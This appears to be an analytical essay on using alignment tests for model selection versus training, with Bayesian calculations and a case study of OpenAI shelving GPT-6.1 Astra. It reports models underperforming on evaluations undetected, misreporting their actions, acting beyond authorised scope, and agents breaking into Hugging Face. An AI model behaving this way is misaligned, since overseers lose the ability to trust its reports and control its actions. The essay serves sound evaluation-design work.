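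This kind of search can miss a reversed topic. A reward model trained on the medicines labels would learn to score detailed answers about medicines higher, so it would rank those pairs among the most consistent in the dataset. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues ask people to check some of the most consistent pairs, but these make up fewer than 0.1% of the data, or at most 26 pairs in a dataset of 26,900. One or two mistakes about medicines among them would look like ordinary noise. People should therefore check the samples from each topic before the ranking, and correct any reversed topic before the developer trains a reward model on the labels.

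## Using a safety test to choose a model rather than to train it

A developer with a good safety test can either train the model to pass it or keep it out of training and use it only to decide which model to release. The test is often more useful when kept out of training, but this advantage shrinks when the candidates are checkpoints from the same training run.

### The same test, used in two ways

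Alignment researchers debated a simple version of this choice in 2025. A model is aligned if it really pursues what its developers intend, and misaligned otherwise. Suppose a developer has a list of training ideas, most of them bad, so only 10% of training runs produce an aligned model. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail.

If the developer uses the test only for selection, they finish a run, test the model, and discard it if it fails. They then start again with another idea from the list until a model passes. Out of 100 runs, 10 produce aligned models, of which 9 pass. The other 90 produce misaligned models, of which 9 also pass. Half of the models that pass are therefore aligned, and the developer needs 1/0.18, or about 5.6, runs on average to get one. In terms of odds,

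odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass if aligned)/P(pass if misaligned).

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. Here it is 0.9/0.1 = 9, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into even odds.

The developer could instead add a penalty for failing the test to the training loss. Suppose the test is easy to evade, so that every misaligned model that fails is close in weight space to a misaligned model that passes. Training moves the weights in small steps, so it will probably reach that passing model before it reaches an aligned one. Nearly every model then passes, the likelihood ratio falls to about 1, and the share of aligned models stays near 10%. Similarly, an exam question no longer picks out the students who know the subject if it is published a week before the exam.

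The 50% figure follows from Bayes' rule if the runs are independent and the rates are fixed. The 10% figure is a judgement about training, because closeness in weight space doesn't determine where training goes. The rest of the loss may already strongly favour one of the two neighbours, in which case a small penalty changes little. In an intermediate case, where the penalty raised the pass rate of misaligned models from 10% to 50% and every aligned model passed, 18% of the passing models would be aligned.

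Refusal training is a partial real example of a safety test losing its power to distinguish between models. In experiments by Maini and colleagues, it made the models safer but also hid a difference between them, and that difference reappeared after maths training.

### Ten checkpoints of one run

The 50% figure depends on each candidate being an independent draw. Checkpoints of one run share most of their data and training, so a fault in one is probably present in the others. Chang, Kuo and colleagues found that models post-trained from the same base model had almost the same weaknesses, even when the seeds differed.

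The 2025 argument doesn't cover this case, but its numbers are easy to carry over. Suppose that a run's ten checkpoints are either all aligned or all misaligned, and that the test errs independently on each one. The chance that a misaligned run has at least one checkpoint that passes is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%.

An aligned run is almost certain to have one. If the developer accepts any run with at least one pass, the share of accepted runs that are aligned is

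0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.65) = 15%.

That is only slightly better than releasing a model without testing it. The developer may not notice, because this rule finds an acceptable run after 1.5 attempts on average instead of 5.6.

Testing ten checkpoints isn't the mistake. The mistake is to act on the one pass and ignore nine failures, which together are strong evidence that the run is misaligned. The next table compares three rules under two assumptions about the test's errors:

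| Rule for accepting a run | Aligned, if the test errs independently on each checkpoint | Aligned, if all ten checkpoints get the same result |
|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint, chosen in advance, passes | 50% | 50% |
| At least one of ten passes | 15% | 50% |
| At least six of ten pass | 99.9% | 50% |

Real tests fall somewhere between the two columns. Randomness in the sampled answers varies from checkpoint to checkpoint, so it averages out over more results. But if none of a test's prompts touch on a fault, the test will miss it in all ten checkpoints. Ten passes can't rule that out, so the 99.9% is far too optimistic in practice. The 15% is still a fair warning about searching a bad run for a checkpoint that happens to pass.

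The calculation fits faults that persist through a run, but it is a poor fit for over-refusal, which can change sharply between checkpoints, as it did in ALLaM. When a behaviour changes that much, a checkpoint that passes may really be better than its neighbours. The developer can check this by testing the checkpoint again on new prompts.

### Rare successes, weak tests and shared ideas

Selection helps little if aligned models are very rare and the test is poor. If 1% of runs produce an aligned model and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the chance that a model is aligned from 1% to about 2%.

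Several weak tests can make up for the lack of a strong one if their errors are independent. Seven tests with a likelihood ratio of 2 each multiply the odds by 128, which raises the chance that a model is aligned from 1% to 56%. But if each test passes 90% of aligned models and 45% of misaligned ones, fewer than half of the aligned models pass all seven, and the developer needs about 118 training runs to find a model that does. Two tests with a likelihood ratio of 9 each would raise the chance to 45% after about 55 runs. Tests that share a judge or a style of prompt also tend to fail together, so seven of them may be worth only two or three independent tests.

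Another objection is that training ideas aren't independent either. The same community comes up with them, and whether each one works depends on how hard alignment turns out to be, so perhaps most of them work or almost none do.

Take the extreme case, with a 10% chance that every idea on the list works and a 90% chance that none does. A developer who keeps trying until a model passes will always get a pass eventually, so the final model is aligned only 10% of the time. The number of failures along the way then matters a great deal:

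| Results so far | Chance that the passing model is aligned |
|---|---|
| Pass on the first run | 50% |
| One failure, then a pass | 10% |
| Two failures, then a pass | 1.2% |

The reply is that reality is probably less extreme. Even if alignment is fairly easy, some ideas will fail, and a test helps to find them. That seems right, but the objection still matters because each failure is evidence against the remaining ideas, particularly those closely related to the one that failed. A developer therefore shouldn't treat the sixth attempt as a fresh start.

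### When a test is better used in training

One response to the argument is that training on a test can raise the share of aligned models as well as weaken the test. The odds formula includes both effects, since training can change both the odds before the test and the likelihood ratio. In the original example, a model selected with the test has a 50% chance of being aligned. Training would do better if it raised the share of aligned models above 50%, even if it made the test completely uninformative.

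The comparison also depends on how many runs the developer can afford. A developer limited to three independent runs has a 55% chance of seeing no model pass. If they release the third model whenever none passes, the released model is aligned 23% of the time overall, so training on the test is better if it produces an aligned model more often than that. A developer who has only one run and must release the result gains nothing from selection and may as well train on whatever helps.

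Training is clearly the better choice for refusals. Hardly anyone would withhold all examples of refusals from training to keep a refusal test informative, because the base model would go on answering harmful requests. Training works less well when a model can pass without having the property the test is meant to measure. A test that rewards models for admitting few mistakes could even favour misaligned models, because it would pass one that admitted nothing and fail an aligned model that reported its occasional mistakes.

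The timing of the test during training also matters, because a more capable checkpoint may be able to pass by deception when a weak early one could not. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with its GPT-6 Astra model, reports that Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection when testers gave it adversarial instructions to evade monitoring. Overall, Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. Still, a test's likelihood ratio can fall as models become more capable, even if nobody trains on the test. This is a reason to test early checkpoints too, although the results may not hold after later training.

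The developer can also learn from failed runs which training ideas to drop. Continuing to draw at random from the same list wastes that information. But if the developer uses test results to choose the next idea, the test starts to influence training.

### How repeated selection overfits a test

Training on a test adjusts billions of weights at once, each in the direction that improves the score. Choosing among ten checkpoints only picks one of ten existing sets of weights, so it fits the model to the test much more slowly.

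The selection bias caused by noise in the test grows slowly with the number of candidates, only about doubling as that number rises from 10 to 1,000. If all the candidates are equally safe, the top scorer of 10 will look about 1.5 standard errors safer than it is, the top scorer of 100 about 2.5, and the top scorer of 1,000 about 3.2.

These numbers are based on the assumption that nobody uses the scores to design the next candidate. In practice, developers examine the failures and change the training data or the rewards. Some changes fix the underlying fault, while others only teach the model to behave well in situations that resemble the test.

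Suppose that in the original example every failed run leads to a change that makes misaligned models 10 percentage points more likely to pass but doesn't make aligned models any more common. A misaligned model then has a 10% chance of passing on the first run, 20% on the second, and so on. The developer gets a pass sooner, after 3.2 runs on average instead of 5.6, but only 28% of the passing models are aligned. The chance of alignment is still 50% for a model that passes on the first run, but it falls to 17% for one that passes on the fifth.

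This result lies between pure selection, at 50%, and training against an easily evaded test, at 10%. A change can raise the test score by fixing the fault or by hiding it, so the developer needs a test that didn't influence the change to tell which happened.

### A model held back at release

In September 2026, OpenAI rejected a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on the basis of alignment tests. It had planned to release the model, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not do so (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

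Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* gives the reasons, based on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The new model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken, and more likely to push ahead without the user's permission or use outside tools when that might be unsafe. But it was better at completing difficult tasks without help and less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness, so a developer choosing on capability alone would probably have released it.

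Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and persisting when a task becomes difficult. Training that rewards a model for overcoming obstacles may also teach it to overcome limits that the user set. That may have happened here, but OpenAI was still investigating the cause.

GPT-6.1's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had done very well on a new test of staying within scope. OpenAI built the test after hundreds of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity exercise. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-6 Astra went beyond the target in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The reports on GPT-6.1 include no scores, so outsiders can't judge the size of the regression, but a good result for one version evidently didn't guarantee that the next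 would behave as well.

OpenAI rejected the finished model but not its base model. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*, the company hopes to build future GPT-6 models on the same base. That is sensible if the fault came from post-training, since a developer can redo that stage at much lower cost than pretraining. A fault from pretraining could carry over to the next candidate.

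The decision shows that OpenAI's tests could fail a model that was nearly ready, and that the company was willing to act on the result. It is little evidence of whether the next candidate will be safe. If that candidate were an independent draw, the rejection wouldn't affect its chances of being safe. If it shares a faulty base model or recipe, the earlier failure makes it less likely to be safe, and a later pass is weaker evidence of safety than a first-time pass would have been. A successful repair would improve its chances, but to confirm that the repair had worked, OpenAI would need tests that hadn't guided it.

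A new candidate followed within two months. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports the release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The article covers the model's professional skills and efficiency, but doesn't mention its base model or its results on the tests that GPT-6.1 failed. The release alone can't show whether OpenAI removed the fault, found a better candidate or relied more on outside safeguards.

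### Which tests to hold back, and how often to reuse them

A developer needs some tests for training and others for selection. The general rule is to hold back tests that a model could pass without having the property they measure, and to limit reuse according to how much each result affects later training:

| Test | Use it in training? | How often to reuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmful requests and similar harmless ones | Yes, but keep separate prompts for testing | Throughout a run to rank checkpoints, with new prompts for the next model |
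| Known jailbreaks | Yes | Without limit, but only to check that old faults haven't returned |
| Honesty about actions and staying within scope | Train the general behaviour, but hold back whole types of scenario | A few times per project, replacing any scenario that has led to a change in training |
| Final release test | No | Once per candidate, for one or two candidates |

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra by rerunning jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and carrying out new rounds of automated attacks. A failure on an old jailbreak means a known fault has returned, but a pass is little evidence of how the model would respond to attacks that nobody has tried yet.

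Holding back whole types of scenario from training works better than holding back randomly chosen prompts. If a developer trains on half of a set of prompts about deleting files without permission, the model may pass the other half and still send emails without permission. A random split also leaves any systematic error by the labellers or the judge in both halves, so the developer should use different scenario writers and a different judge for the final test. The developer should also keep the test material off the web, where it could end up in pretraining data.

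How many times a developer can reuse a safety test depends on how often it passes a misaligned model. Suppose a project produces only misaligned models and the test's errors are independent. If each model has a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 19% in two attempts and 41% in five. If each has a 1% chance, the chance that at least one passes is only 18% in 20 attempts. A developer who will accept a risk of about 20% can therefore use the weaker test twice and the stronger one about 20 times, provided that nobody uses the results to change the next candidate. The developer should set that limit before the first test and count every attempt, including tests of checkpoints they never meant to release.

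OpenAI also requires models to pass an alignment evaluation before its own staff can use them. If this kind of internal check draws on the same scenarios as the release test, each check counts as a use of that test, so a developer that runs one needs a second set of scenarios. The people who run the release test should initially report only whether the model passed. Once the training team reads the failures to fix them, those scenarios become development material, and the next candidate needs new ones.
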